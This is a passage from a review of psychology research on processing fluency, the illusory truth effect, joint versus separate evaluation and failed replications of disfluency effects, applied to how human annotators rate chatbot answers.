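An item like "phrawg" is peculiar in other ways too, so it helps to keep the items the same and change what people expect. A follow-up, *The source of feelings of familiarity* (2000), presented items either alone or in a context that rhymed with them or was related in meaning. Items that felt strongly familiar when presented alone felt new in context. This fits the account if the context led people to expect an easy item, so its ease no longer surprised them.

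*The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001) states the account in general terms. People constantly monitor how coherent their processing is. When it differs from what they expected, they look for a cause, and if they attribute the difference to past experience, the thing feels familiar. Someone judging whether a statement is true might attribute the difference to the statement's truth instead.

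### Truth and liking in mixed lists

Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008), in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth*, applied the account to belief. Participants read a series of statements and then one whose colour contrast either matched the others or differed from them. They rated high-contrast statements as truer than low-contrast ones, but only when the contrast had just changed. The effect of contrast (d = 0.51) was about four times the size of the one Reber and Schwarz had found. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) reported a similar pattern for moral judgments. People found offences such as eating the family's dead dog less objectionable when the description was in clear print, but only if the preceding descriptions had been in faint print.

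Aktepe and Heck could not reproduce the result for truth ratings. They ran two online studies, one preregistered, and also varied how many statements appeared before the contrast changed. Neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected truth ratings. People still read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did affect processing. These results count against both the relative and the absolute account, at least for ease that comes from print.

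The evidence on repetition is more relevant to typical text. In most experiments on truth and liking, participants rate repeated items mixed with new ones, so the repeated items seem easy by comparison. *Mix me a list* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments in which some participants rated a mixed list and others rated only repeated items. Repetition strongly increased both belief and liking in the mixed lists, with an effect size for truth of 1.13, about three times the average in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. Both effects disappeared when participants rated only repeated items. Repetition had presumably made the items easier to process in either case, so ease seems to have had no influence when there were no harder items for comparison.

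Another possibility is that people adjusted how they used the rating scale. In 1999 Michael Birnbaum asked some people how large the number 9 is and others how large 221 is, and 9 got the higher average rating. People presumably compared 9 with other single digits and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Similarly, people who see only repeated statements may find all of them more believable but still spread their ratings over the whole scale, which would hide the effect of repetition.

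Wänke and Hansen also cite the earlier meta-analysis, *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010). In it, truth ratings of repeated statements differed more from ratings of new statements than from the ratings the same statements received at first sight. This would be expected if contrast raises belief in repeated statements and lowers belief in new ones. But to measure a rise from first sight, researchers have to ask people to judge the statements' truth at first sight, and such judgments weaken the illusory truth effect. The smaller difference could therefore have a cause unrelated to contrast.

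Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) provide separate evidence in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*. They showed people difficult trivia claims, some with a photo that didn't indicate whether the claim was true. For example, the claim that the liquid metal in thermometers is magnesium might appear with a photo of a thermometer, a photo of a lizard or no photo. A related photo can make it easier to think of things connected with the claim. In the first of eight experiments, 208 people each saw some claims with a related photo, some with an unrelated photo and some with no photo. They were more inclined to answer "true" when the photo was related than when there was no photo (d = 0.20), but unrelated photos made no difference.

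Unrelated photos reduced belief when people saw them alongside claims without photos but saw no related photos. When each person saw only one kind of claim, neither type of photo had any effect. This supports the relative account, except that unrelated photos did not lower belief when they appeared alongside related ones, where they should have seemed most difficult. That result surprised Newman and colleagues. People answered only "true" or "false", so a stretched rating scale cannot explain the results, but they may still assume that about half the claims in a quiz are true and answer accordingly.

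Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect of repetition between mixed lists and separate groups, but they had too few effect sizes from separate groups to tell whether one exists.

### Whether context changes the feeling or its use

Wänke and Hansen think context mostly changes how much people rely on the feeling of ease, though a neighbouring text could also make a response feel easier by contrast. Their evidence comes from an experiment in which participants thought of either two or eight arguments for or against internet voting. People usually favour a position more after thinking of two arguments for it than after thinking of eight, because two come easily, which suggests there are many more.

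Before this task, participants did four others that became either harder or easier, so they expected this one to be hard or easy. The number of arguments had its usual effect only when the task's difficulty differed from what they expected. But expectation made little difference to how easy participants said it was to produce two arguments, or how difficult they said it was to produce eight. If this also happens in annotation, asking annotators how easy each response was to read would not reveal how much that ease affected their choice.

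People can also learn whether to rely on ease. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, asked students to judge trivia statements in clear or faint print and gave them invented feedback. Some learned that clear statements tended to be true, and others that clarity was unrelated to truth. Across five experiments, people relied on ease more when the feedback had indicated that it was a good guide to truth. This supports the idea that people treat ease as evidence and adjust how much they rely on it, although feedback teaches them this much more directly than a change in the difficulty of neighbouring items does.

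### How much ease is worth without a contrast

Winkielman and colleagues accept that surprise matters but argue that much of the value of ease does not depend on it. Smooth processing saves effort, which they think is rewarding in itself. They point out that people enjoy familiar foods that don't surprise them, and that two push-ups feel easy and 20 feel hard regardless of what people expected.

These examples show that expectation is not the only thing that matters, but they are weak evidence that reading ease has an absolute effect. Familiar food also tastes good and fills the stomach, so people may like it for those reasons. Twenty push-ups are far harder than two, whereas two competent answers may differ by less than a second of reading time. A large difference in effort could feel unpleasant on its own even if a small one mattered only by comparison. Wänke and Hansen do not claim that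 the absolute level of fluency is irrelevant.

Winkielman and colleagues also note that unexpected ease can be unwelcome, as when a puzzle turns out to be too simple. The solver has misjudged either the puzzle or their own ability, and may be disappointed. An annotator who asked for a demanding physics explanation might be similarly disappointed by one that reads like a children's book.

In Oppenheimer's experiments, each student read only one version of a text and tended to think less of authors who wrote in a complicated way. This effect could still be relative, because students have read many essays and know roughly how hard one should be. Wänke and Hansen make the same point about a difficult font, which is both hard to read and harder than readers expect. A fair test of the relative account has to control the standard of comparison, because its supporters can otherwise explain almost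 any effect of ease by proposing a standard that the reader brought along.

### What people notice when they see two options

Comparison also affects how people judge content. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one ($27 against $19 on average). People who saw only one offered more if it was the intact one ($24 against $20).

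Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People who see both dictionaries (joint evaluation) can compare the number of entries, whereas people who see only one (separate evaluation) rely on the condition of the cover. In a 1998 study, Hsee found the same reversal with ice cream. People who saw one serving offered more for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces in a cup that was too big, but people who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces.

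Ease of reading is probably more like the torn cover than the number of entries, because a reader can tell that a sentence is tangled without seeing another version. Completeness is harder to judge from a single answer. An answer about bread that explains the gas but not why the dough traps it may seem complete until the reader sees one that explains both. Comparison could therefore reduce the influence of ease by revealing differences in content, though it also makes differences in ease more obvious. Annotators often reread parts of the answers, which gives them more chances to notice both kinds of difference.

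Seeing that two answers differ does not always help an annotator judge between them. If one answer says that dough should rise for one hour and the other says three, an annotator who doesn't bake learns that at least one may be wrong, but not which. The annotator might look it up, or might go by which answer sounds more convincing, and that could depend on how easy each answer is to read.

In 2004 Hsee and Jiao Zhang described a "distinction bias", in which people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. Chatbot users usually see only one answer, so an annotator comparing two answers could reject one for slight clumsiness that a user would never have noticed.

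### A worked example with three answers

Suppose that three answers have the same content but score 4, 6 and 8 for ease of reading on an invented scale from 0 to 10. On the absolute account, each point of ease adds 0.1 to a helpfulness rating. On the relative account, each point above the standard adds 0.1 and each point below it subtracts 0.1. Someone who reads a single answer after a run of equally easy ones uses that run as the standard. Someone who reads a pair uses the other answer. The effect of ease on the rating of the middle answer is then as follows:

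| How people read the middle answer (ease 6) | Standard | Absolute account | Relative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, after equally easy answers | 6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Beside the harder answer | 4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Beside the easier answer | 8 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Both accounts predict that people will prefer the easier answer in a pair, so the size of the gap is more informative than which answer an annotator chooses. When the middle answer appears beside the harder one, the absolute account predicts a gap of 0.2 points (0.6 minus 0.4). The relative account predicts 0.4, because the middle answer gains 0.2 and the harder one loses 0.2. When separate groups read the two answers, each after a run of answers as easy as the one being judged, the absolute account still predicts a gap of 0.2, while the relative account predicts no gap.

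The doubling in pairs depends on readers judging each answer against the other. If they judged each against the average of the two, the relative account would also give a gap of 0.2 in pairs. Researchers therefore need to compare results from pairs with results from separate readings.

Suppose the harder answer also includes a useful step that the middle one omits. People who read only the harder answer might give this step 0.1 points of credit, while people who see both answers might give it 0.5. On the absolute account, the middle answer would lead by 0.1 when the answers are read separately, but the harder answer would lead by 0.3 when they are read side by side. The harder answer would still lead by 0.1 side by side on the relative account, where comparison also doubles the influence of ease.

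### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the absolute and relative accounts on text by writing plain and tangled versions of the same answers and confirming with reading times that the plain ones are easier. One group would rate only plain answers and another only tangled ones. A third would rate a mixture, one answer at a time, and a fourth would see the two versions of each answer side by side. If the absolute account is right, plain answers should have a similar advantage throughout. If the relative account is right, the advantage should appear in the mixed list and in the pairs, but the first two groups' ratings should differ little or not at all once each group is used to its own kind of text.

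Detecting a d of 0.2 between two separate groups with 80% probability would take about 400 people in each. The researchers would also need to guard against people adjusting their use of the rating scale. They could let readers bet small sums on whether each answer would help someone complete a task, since a dollar is worth the same whichever answers a person has read.

A second part of the experiment could add a useful step to half of the tangled answers. If people gave more credit for the step when they read answers in pairs than when they read them separately, comparison would be drawing attention to content, as Hsee's explanation implies. The researchers could then measure whether this extra credit outweighs any increase in the influence of ease.

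## Time pressure, mental load and careful judgment

The third premise of the claim about annotators is that ease still affects judgments when people compare texts carefully. Many psychologists would expect care to weaken this effect. According to dual-process theories, people can judge something quickly from simple cues, such as how familiar it feels, or slowly by examining its content. Examining the content requires both free attention and a wish to be accurate, so hurried, distracted or indifferent people should rely more on ease. If that is right, developers could reduce typicality bias by giving annotators more time, fewer distractions or better pay.

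### Time limits on the decision

Psychologists at the University of Mannheim tested time limits in three experiments on the illusory truth effect. In the first, 70 students read trivia statements and guessed whether a man or a woman had written each one. Five minutes later they judged the truth of some of these statements and some new ones. Each statement appeared for three seconds before the students could answer. One group then had 650 milliseconds to respond. The other group was told to think carefully and took 2.3 seconds on average. The hurried group judged 62% of the repeated statements true, compared with 61% in the careful group, and the time limit did not significantly change the effect of repetition.

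These statements were so obscure that thinking longer may not have helped. The second experiment, with 149 people, therefore added easy statements and played recordings of them all, so that nobody could gain time by reading faster. The third, with 98 people, reworded the repeated statements and based each person's time limit on their own earlier speed. The time limit again made no significant difference. Across all three experiments, the effect of repetition was slightly smaller with a time limit (g = 0.45) than without one (g = 0.54). In the last two, people with a time limit also told true statements from false ones as well as people without one, so they must have retrieved what they knew very quickly.

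These limits shortened the decision but left time to take in the statement. A strict time limit for annotators would also reduce their reading time. At 300 words a minute, the average prompt and pair of responses in the study by de Langis and colleagues takes about 70 seconds to read once. An annotator with less time than that has to skim, and could miss the error that should have decided the choice.

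### A second task that occupies memory

Mental load has had clearer effects, at least on judgments based on how easily things come to mind. In *Relying on accessible content versus accessibility experiences*, Greifeneder and Bless (2007) asked 87 students to think of either two or five reasons for a new quarterly surgery fee. Half the students then had to remember an eight-digit number while giving their opinion of the fee, with seven seconds for each question. People who judge by content should favour the fee more after finding five reasons, while people who judge by ease should favour it more after finding two.

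In a second experiment, 80 students recalled two or eight occasions when they had been assertive, then rated their assertiveness while remembering a two-digit or eight-digit number. The table gives the average ratings.

| Judgment | Load | Few items recalled | Many items recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery fee | None | 3.46 | 4.29 |
| Surgery fee | Eight digits | 3.81 | 2.81 |
| Own assertiveness | Two digits | 4.40 | 5.65 |
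| Own assertiveness | Eight digits | 5.46 | 4.82 |

In both experiments, load significantly changed the effect of recalling more items. The evidence within each row is weaker, since only the difference for two digits is significant in a two-sided test. But response times support the explanation. Students remembering two digits took longer to rate themselves after recalling eight occasions (5.9 seconds) than after recalling two (4.7 seconds), as if they were weighing each one. Students remembering eight digits took about 4 seconds in both cases.

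Distracted people could still discount how easily reasons came to mind. In a third experiment, 43 men had to remember an eight-digit number. Greifeneder and Bless told some of them that the yellow screen had affected their verbal creativity, which gave them an irrelevant explanation for that ease. These men favoured the fee more after finding five reasons, while the rest favoured it more after two. Menon and Raghubir (2003), however, report that discounting takes mental capacity and that the influence of ease returns under load. The timing may matter, because Greifeneder and Bless gave their explanation before the men had to memorise the number.

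Careful judgment seems to reduce the effect of repetition on perceived truth only when people have attention to spare. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) gave 113 students a string of letters and had half of them remember it while rating statements. They also told some students to rate intuitively and others carefully. Careful students with nothing to remember rated 71% of repeated statements and 46% of new ones as true, a gap of 25 points. The gap was 33 to 40 points in the other three groups, so much of the effect remained even with care and no memory load. However, in an unpublished study, Nadarevic and Rinnewitz found no difference between intuitive and careful instructions.

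### Care at the first reading

Care has a larger effect when people first see a claim. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, reports four experiments that mixed true statements with false ones, such as "The largest ocean on Earth is the Atlantic". Participants first rated how interesting or how true each statement was, then took the usual truth test. In the last two experiments, with 68 and 89 students, a final quiz showed which facts each student knew. The table shows how much repetition changed the ratings of false statements on a six-point scale.

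| First task | Student knew the fact: same session | Student knew the fact: two days later | Student did not know it: same session | Student did not know it: two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | +0.29 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Rating truth | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.15 | +0.17 |

Rating truth at the start removed the effect for students who knew the relevant fact but did not help those who didn't, which fits the idea that the question brings knowledge to mind. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) reports two experiments with 575 people in which an early focus on accuracy also weakened the effect for news headlines.

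Knowledge cannot fully explain this, because the same thing happened with brands that did not exist. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed people statements about made-up brands, with some statements labelled as advertising. Repetition made the statements seem truer to 527 people who had only read them the first time. In a separate experiment, 519 people rated the truth of each statement as they first read it, and repetition had no significant effect on their judgments about a minute later.

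Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement store a mental "true" or "false" tag and sometimes retrieve it later. In support of this, the advertising label slightly lowered later ratings among people who had first judged truth, but had no significant effect among those who had only read the statements. Such tags may fade. In *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014) found that the truth effect was absent after ten minutes but had returned after a week.

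Early warnings can also help. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) report that the truth effect was more than twice as large when they did not warn people beforehand that some statements would be false. The difference remained three to six days later. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from such warnings, but it compared experiments that differed in many other ways, so these direct tests are better evidence.

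A general reminder just before the later judgment seems to do little to reduce the truth effect, but more specific advice can help. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, reduced the effect by explaining it to participants and asking them to prevent it. In one experiment, they asked participants to do this by considering whether they had already seen each statement. Nadarevic and Ziegler, in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets*, report that earlier warnings of this kind had reduced the effect without eliminating it.

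### Rewards and reflective people

In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021), 321 participants judged 120 statements. One group gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, another gained or lost 5 cents, and a third had no bonus. The groups with a bonus took about half a second longer over each statement but were no more accurate. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by about 12 percentage points with a bonus and 13 without.

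However, people in all three groups were right only 51 to 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Paying people can make them search their memory for longer, but they still can't recall a fact they never learned. The experiment therefore shows that payment does not stop people from relying on repetition when they have little other information. It is weaker evidence about experts who could find the mistake with more effort.

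Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes a similar result from Nadia Brashier and David Rand, who ran two experiments with more than 1,100 online workers. Some workers could win a dollar if one of their 32 answers, picked at random, was correct. The offer made no difference, even when a reminder came with every statement. But the incentive was weak, since each correct answer was worth about three cents on average.

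Brashier and Rand also gave the workers a test of reflective thinking. One question was what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. The correct answer is second, though first is tempting. Workers who did well on the test responded no more to the money than others did. De Keersmaecker and colleagues likewise found that the truth effect did not depend on cognitive ability or thinking style.

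The truth effect is a poor measure of a person's susceptibility, so these results do not show that reflection is useless. The German dissertation *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion* found almost no correlation between the effects that the same people showed on two occasions. If that correlation were 0.05, the noise would make a true correlation of 0.3 between reflection and susceptibility appear as only about 0.07. Developers who screen annotators for reflective thinking therefore can't count on reducing the bias, but there is little evidence that screening doesn't help.

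### Why early care works better

Reading statements carefully the first time can remove the effect of repetition, but having more time to judge them later does not reduce it. The second finding is hard to reconcile with a simple fluency account, in which people use ease as a shortcut when thinking takes effort, because a time limit should then have increased the effect. The account could still hold if hurrying also makes differences in ease harder to notice. In the first Mannheim experiment, unhurried students answered repeated statements about 590 milliseconds faster than new ones, but hurried students answered them only 45 milliseconds faster.

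The referential theory explains the results with time limits more simply. If people judge truth from the links between ideas in memory, and those links become active automatically, having less time to decide should change little. But the theory does not readily explain why judging a statement's truth at first exposure removes the truth effect, since judging a statement should strengthen the links at least as much as reading it does. Unkelbach and Rom even found that relating statements to oneself at first exposure produced a larger truth effect than noting where they appeared on the screen.

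The protection may depend on remembering the first judgment. Someone who remembers rejecting a claim can reject it again without relying on how familiar it feels. This would explain why the protection for invented brands was good after a minute, and why protection can disappear within a week. It can last longer for facts that people know, perhaps because the first judgment linked the claim to that knowledge.

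The comparison between early and late care is also not entirely fair, because the hurried groups had apparently lost little useful thinking. The Mannheim time limits did not make people worse at telling true statements from false ones. Checking a source or working through an argument takes far longer than a second, and no one in these experiments had the chance to do either.

### Correcting too much, and giving reasons

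Careful people may also correct for ease of reading when they should not, or correct too much. In a second experiment, Garcia-Marques and colleagues showed 62 women new statements in clear or pale print. Those told to judge carefully and given nothing to remember rated the clear statements as less true than the pale ones, while the other groups showed the usual preference for clear print. Each group had only about 15 people, and Aktepe and Heck found no effect of contrast in a similar task. The reversal therefore needs replication, though it resembles Oppenheimer's result with the faint printout.

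Garcia-Marques and colleagues suggest that people see print as irrelevant to truth but familiar content as a reasonable guide to it, which would explain why careful students overcorrected for print but not for familiarity. An annotator might similarly mark down a neatly formatted answer as superficial but not correct for familiar phrasing. Correcting too little is also a risk. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite evidence that people underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgments of truth.

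Asking for reasons can change a preference in another way, by drawing attention to whatever is easy to put into words. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste strawberry jams. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply rated the jams. In a later experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who explained their feelings about posters before choosing one to take home were less satisfied with it weeks later. An annotator can point to a factual mistake, so the risk should be greatest for jokes, stories and tone, where preferences, like tastes in jam and posters, are hard to explain.

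Requiring annotators to give a fixed number of reasons could add another bias. In the experiments by Greifeneder and Bless, distracted students viewed the surgery fee less favorably after having to find five reasons for it. An annotator who struggles to list five merits of a good answer might likewise judge it less favorably.

### When careful judgment should help in a rating task

If these results carry over to annotation, careful judgment should help most when the annotator can tell that one answer is better, either from knowledge or by looking something up. For example, an annotator who doesn't bake can't work out how long dough should rise just by concentrating.

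The annotator also needs few distractions, a reason to be accurate and enough time to read both answers in full. Checking each claim on the first reading, before forming an overall impression, is probably better than reconsidering the choice at the end. Guidelines could include an instruction to mark claims as right, wrong or uncertain while reading. A bonus makes sense only if it rewards accuracy that someone has checked independently. A bonus for agreeing with other annotators could strengthen a bias they share.

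Zhang and colleagues define typicality bias for pairs of equally useful answers. If annotators have to pick one, even experts with plenty of time may choose the answer that is easier to process, because there is no difference in usefulness to find. Care would then help only if they could recognise that the answers were equally useful and report a tie.

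## Which fluency and disfluency findings have replicated

The best-known replication failure in fluency research concerns a 2007 finding by Adam Alter and colleagues that people reason better when a problem is hard to read. They argued that a reader who struggles with the print takes the problem itself to be hard, stops trusting their first answer and thinks again. If that were right, readers would examine difficult text more closely, which could offset the effects of ease on liking and belief.

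### Hard fonts and reasoning

Alter and colleagues gave forty Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Half the students read the problems in clear black print and averaged 1.90 correct answers, while the other half read them in small, pale grey italics and averaged 2.45 (d = 0.71, p = 0.03).

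In another experiment by Alter and colleagues, 41 people worked on syllogisms, short arguments whose conclusion may or may not follow from the premises. People who read them in a hard-to-read font got 64% right, and people who read them in an easy-to-read font got 42% right (d = 0.63, p = 0.051). These figures cover only two of the six syllogisms, because the researchers excluded the other four as too easy or too hard to show a difference.

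*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original maths experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. The 7,367 participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with normal fonts and 1.42 with hard-to-read ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read fonts ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, whereas the original experiment found 0.55 more. Only the original experiment found significantly higher scores with the hard-to-read font.

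That result came from a single problem, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard font solved it, but only four of the 20 with the clear font did. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the original p-value would have been 0.36 if half of the clear-font group had solved it too. The hard font probably looked helpful because the clear-font group happened to do badly.

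The Many Labs 2 project (2018) repeated 28 published effects in laboratories in many countries, including the syllogism test. The original researchers advised using only samples tested in English in a laboratory, partly because people online could enlarge the print. The 2,580 people in those samples averaged 1.10 correct answers with the hard font and 1.13 with the easy one. Across all 6,935 participants, d was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.01). In *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) found that hard fonts did not help with verbal problems either, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

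A hard-to-read font could make people think harder without improving their answers. People did take slightly longer over the maths problems in such a font, about 53 seconds instead of 50, but slower reading could account for that. Meyer and colleagues also cite work in which hard-to-read fonts did not widen people's pupils, a sign of mental effort, or make them less confident in their answers. There is therefore little evidence that hard-to-read print makes people think harder. These tests changed only the print, however, and a convoluted sentence might still make readers think harder because they have to work out what it means.

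### Hard fonts and memory

Some obstacles, which psychologists call desirable difficulties, improve learning. For example, people remember the word pair "salt" and "pepper" better if they fill in the missing letters of "p_pp_r" than if they read the whole word. In *Fortune favors the bold (and the italicized)*, Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) tested whether a hard-to-read font is also a desirable difficulty.

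Researchers gave 28 people 90 seconds to memorise 21 facts about three invented species of alien, such as the diet of the "pangerish". About 15 minutes later, people who had read the facts in a clear font answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, and people who had read them in a hard-to-read font answered 86.5% correctly. The researchers then changed the fonts of worksheets and slides for 222 high-school students in Ohio. Students given the harder-to-read fonts did better on their normal class tests (d = 0.45).

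The classroom result is weaker than it looks because Diemand-Yauman and colleagues assigned whole classes to each font but analysed the students as if each had been assigned separately. A class that was stronger to begin with could therefore explain the difference. In regular physics, students given the hard-to-read font scored 1.55 standard deviations higher, far more than a change of font could plausibly produce. The average gap in the other five courses was 0.24, and in chemistry the students given the clear font scored slightly higher.

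The entry *Fortune favors the* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Rummer and colleagues. None of their three experiments found an effect on learning. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined 25 articles covering 3,135 participants. Texts that were hard to read or hear had no average effect on recall (d = −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.11) or on people's ability to apply what they had learned (d = 0.03). An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Harder-to-Read mean Better-to-Learn?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016), found that difficulty harmed learning (d = −0.36).

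The 2018 recall estimate contains some errors. The team entered two results with the wrong sign, one in each direction, and recorded another as −0.64 instead of about −0.14. Correcting an error of 0.5 in one of 39 equally weighted results moves the average by only about 0.01, so a few such mistakes could not hide an effect of 0.45, though they make the exact estimate less trustworthy.

In 2018, researchers at RMIT University released Sans Forgetica, a typeface with slanted, broken letters that they designed to help people remember what they read. Andrea Taylor and colleagues tested it in 2020 in four experiments with 882 people. Participants found it harder to read than Arial but did not remember more. Jason Geller and colleagues also found no benefit in separate experiments that year.

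Making single words harder to perceive sometimes helps people remember them. *Perceptual Disfluency and Recognition Memory* lists several ways of producing this effect, such as blurring words heavily, turning them upside down or covering them up a moment after they appear. But Yue, Castel and Bjork (2012) point out that such difficulty has made no difference in other experiments and has harmed memory in some. Perhaps it helps only when identifying the word takes real effort, which an ugly but legible font rarely requires.

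### Hard names and risk

Hard fonts were supposed to change how people reason, but other experiments test whether difficulty changes people's opinion of a thing, as in the research on liking and belief. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked 20 students to judge how harmful supposed food additives were from their names alone. On a seven-point scale, hard names such as "Hnegripitrom" averaged 4.12 and easier ones such as "Magnalroxate" 3.70. In a second experiment, 15 students rated the hard names as more harmful (4.76 against 3.68) and newer.

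A third experiment, with 35 students, used the names of amusement-park rides. Some students looked for exciting rides, and others wanted to avoid rides that might make them sick. Hard names made rides seem more exciting to the first group and riskier to the second. If people simply liked easy names more, they should have expected rides with easy names to be more exciting as well as safer. Song and Schwarz conclude that a hard name makes something seem unfamiliar, and that people expect unfamiliar things to be risky.

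The experiments used only ten additive names and six ride names. The statistical tests showed that the results would probably hold for other students, but not that they would hold for other names. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, Bahník and Vranka (2017) found that the results did not hold for other names.

The researchers originally set out to study a different question, about naive theories. People expect a serial killer or a poison with a familiar name to be more dangerous, so an easy name should increase the perceived danger. One early study found this reversal but later ones did not, so the researchers suspected that the particular names mattered.

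Bahník's dissertation describes two tests with new names. In the first, 572 online workers each rated ten names drawn from the ten original additives and 50 new ones. Each extra point of difficulty, on a five-point scale, raised the perceived harm of the original names by 0.48 points, but that of the new names by only 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.39). In the second, with 186 Czech participants, the increases were 0.15 for the original names and 0.03 for the new ones (−0.06 to 0.11). Even among the new names, harder ones still seemed newer. The effect of difficulty on perceived harm differed significantly between the original and new names only when the researchers combined both tests (p = 0.03), so it is uncertain whether the original names are special.

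In a further test, 950 people rated the risk of rides with 206 different names. Rides with names that were harder to pronounce seemed riskier, but those names also tended to be longer, and the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Length can itself make a name hard to pronounce, so this control may have removed part of a real effect. The additive names all had 12 letters, so they avoid this problem.

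Three other teams had already reported replicating the risk effect, but two of them reused Song and Schwarz's names and the third used only four names.

### Two claims with different records

Researchers often discuss two claims together as fluency effects. The first is that ease of processing changes how people judge something, such as how true or safe it seems. The second is that difficulty makes people think more carefully. Either could be true without the other. For example, a reader might rate a hard-to-read answer lower without examining it more closely.

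The table compares the main effects. The later tests are the largest relevant ones discussed here, and only the estimate for repetition and belief is corrected for missing studies.

| Effect | Original finding | Largest later test | Size in later test | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ease and judgments of a thing** | | | | |
| Repetition raises belief | Truth ratings rose over three sessions (1977) | Meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, 31,184 people | g = 0.37 | Well supported |
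| Repetition raises liking | 11 of 12 invented characters rated better when shown more often (1968) | Van Dessel and colleagues, 3,623 people | 0.05 to 0.07 | Supported, but often small and absent for faces in one set of experiments |
| Clear print raises belief | d = 0.13, 229 people | Aktepe and Heck, two online studies | No reliable effect | Doubtful |
| Native accent raises belief | About 5% of the scale, 28 people | Swiss survey, 377 people | No reliable effect | Doubtful |
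| Plain wording makes the writer seem more intelligent | 4.80 against 4.26 out of 7, 85 people | Markowitz, 274 and 250 people (a different design) | 0.15 and 0.17 points the other way | Unsettled, with weak original statistics |
| Hard names seem newer | 4.72 against 3.69 out of 7, 15 people | Bahník, 100 people | 0.21 points per point of difficulty | Supported |
| Hard names seem riskier | 4.12 against 3.70 out of 7, 20 people | Bahník, 950 people | About zero after controlling for length | Doubtful |
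| **Difficulty and thinking** | | | | |
| Hard fonts help with maths problems | d = 0.71, 40 people | Meyer and colleagues, 7,367 people | d = −0.01 | Failed |
| Hard fonts help with syllogisms | d = 0.63, 41 people | Many Labs 2, 6,935 people | d = −0.03 | Failed |
| Hard fonts help memory | d = 0.45, 222 people | Xie and colleagues, 3,135 people | d = −0.01 | No general effect |

The evidence that ease of processing affects people's judgments is mixed. Repetition has the best support, while the effects of print, accents and names on belief or perceived risk are doubtful. The claim that difficulty changes how people think has fared much worse, as all three effects it predicts were close to zero in tests with thousands of people.

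The effects that have replicated tend to be on judgments closely related to the feeling of ease or familiarity. People judge things with hard-to-pronounce names to be newer, but not reliably riskier. In the meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues, people expected to remember less from hard-to-read texts (d = −0.43), though they remembered just as much. An annotator's judgment of helpfulness is less closely related to ease than a judgment of novelty is.

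### Small samples and missing studies

Small experiments exaggerate the effects they detect. With 20 people in each group, as in the original maths experiment, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least 0.64. If the true effect were 0.2, only about one such experiment in ten would reach significance, and each of those would overstate the effect at least threefold. When journals mostly publish significant results, readers see mainly the exaggerated estimates.

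Meyer and colleagues counted more than 133 academic articles and at least three bestselling books that cited the maths finding, usually without qualification. An earlier team had already failed to replicate it in three populations.

Small samples are less of a problem for the effect of repetition on belief, because many experiments have found it and its average size is still well above zero after correction. Most of the other effects on judgment have too few published studies for a reliable correction.

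### Replies from the defenders

Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied in 2013 that difficulty prompts analytic thinking but does not always make people more accurate. They suggested that a hard-to-read font helps only people who are able to solve the problems, because thinking more does not help anyone else.

This prediction also failed, though it was reasonable. Across four samples at Yale, students averaged 2.16 correct answers with normal fonts and 2.09 with hard-to-read ones. Meyer and colleagues also told some participants that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. The 2,145 people who then solved all three problems were clearly able to, but before the hint they had scored almost the same with normal fonts (2.46) and hard-to-read ones (2.45).

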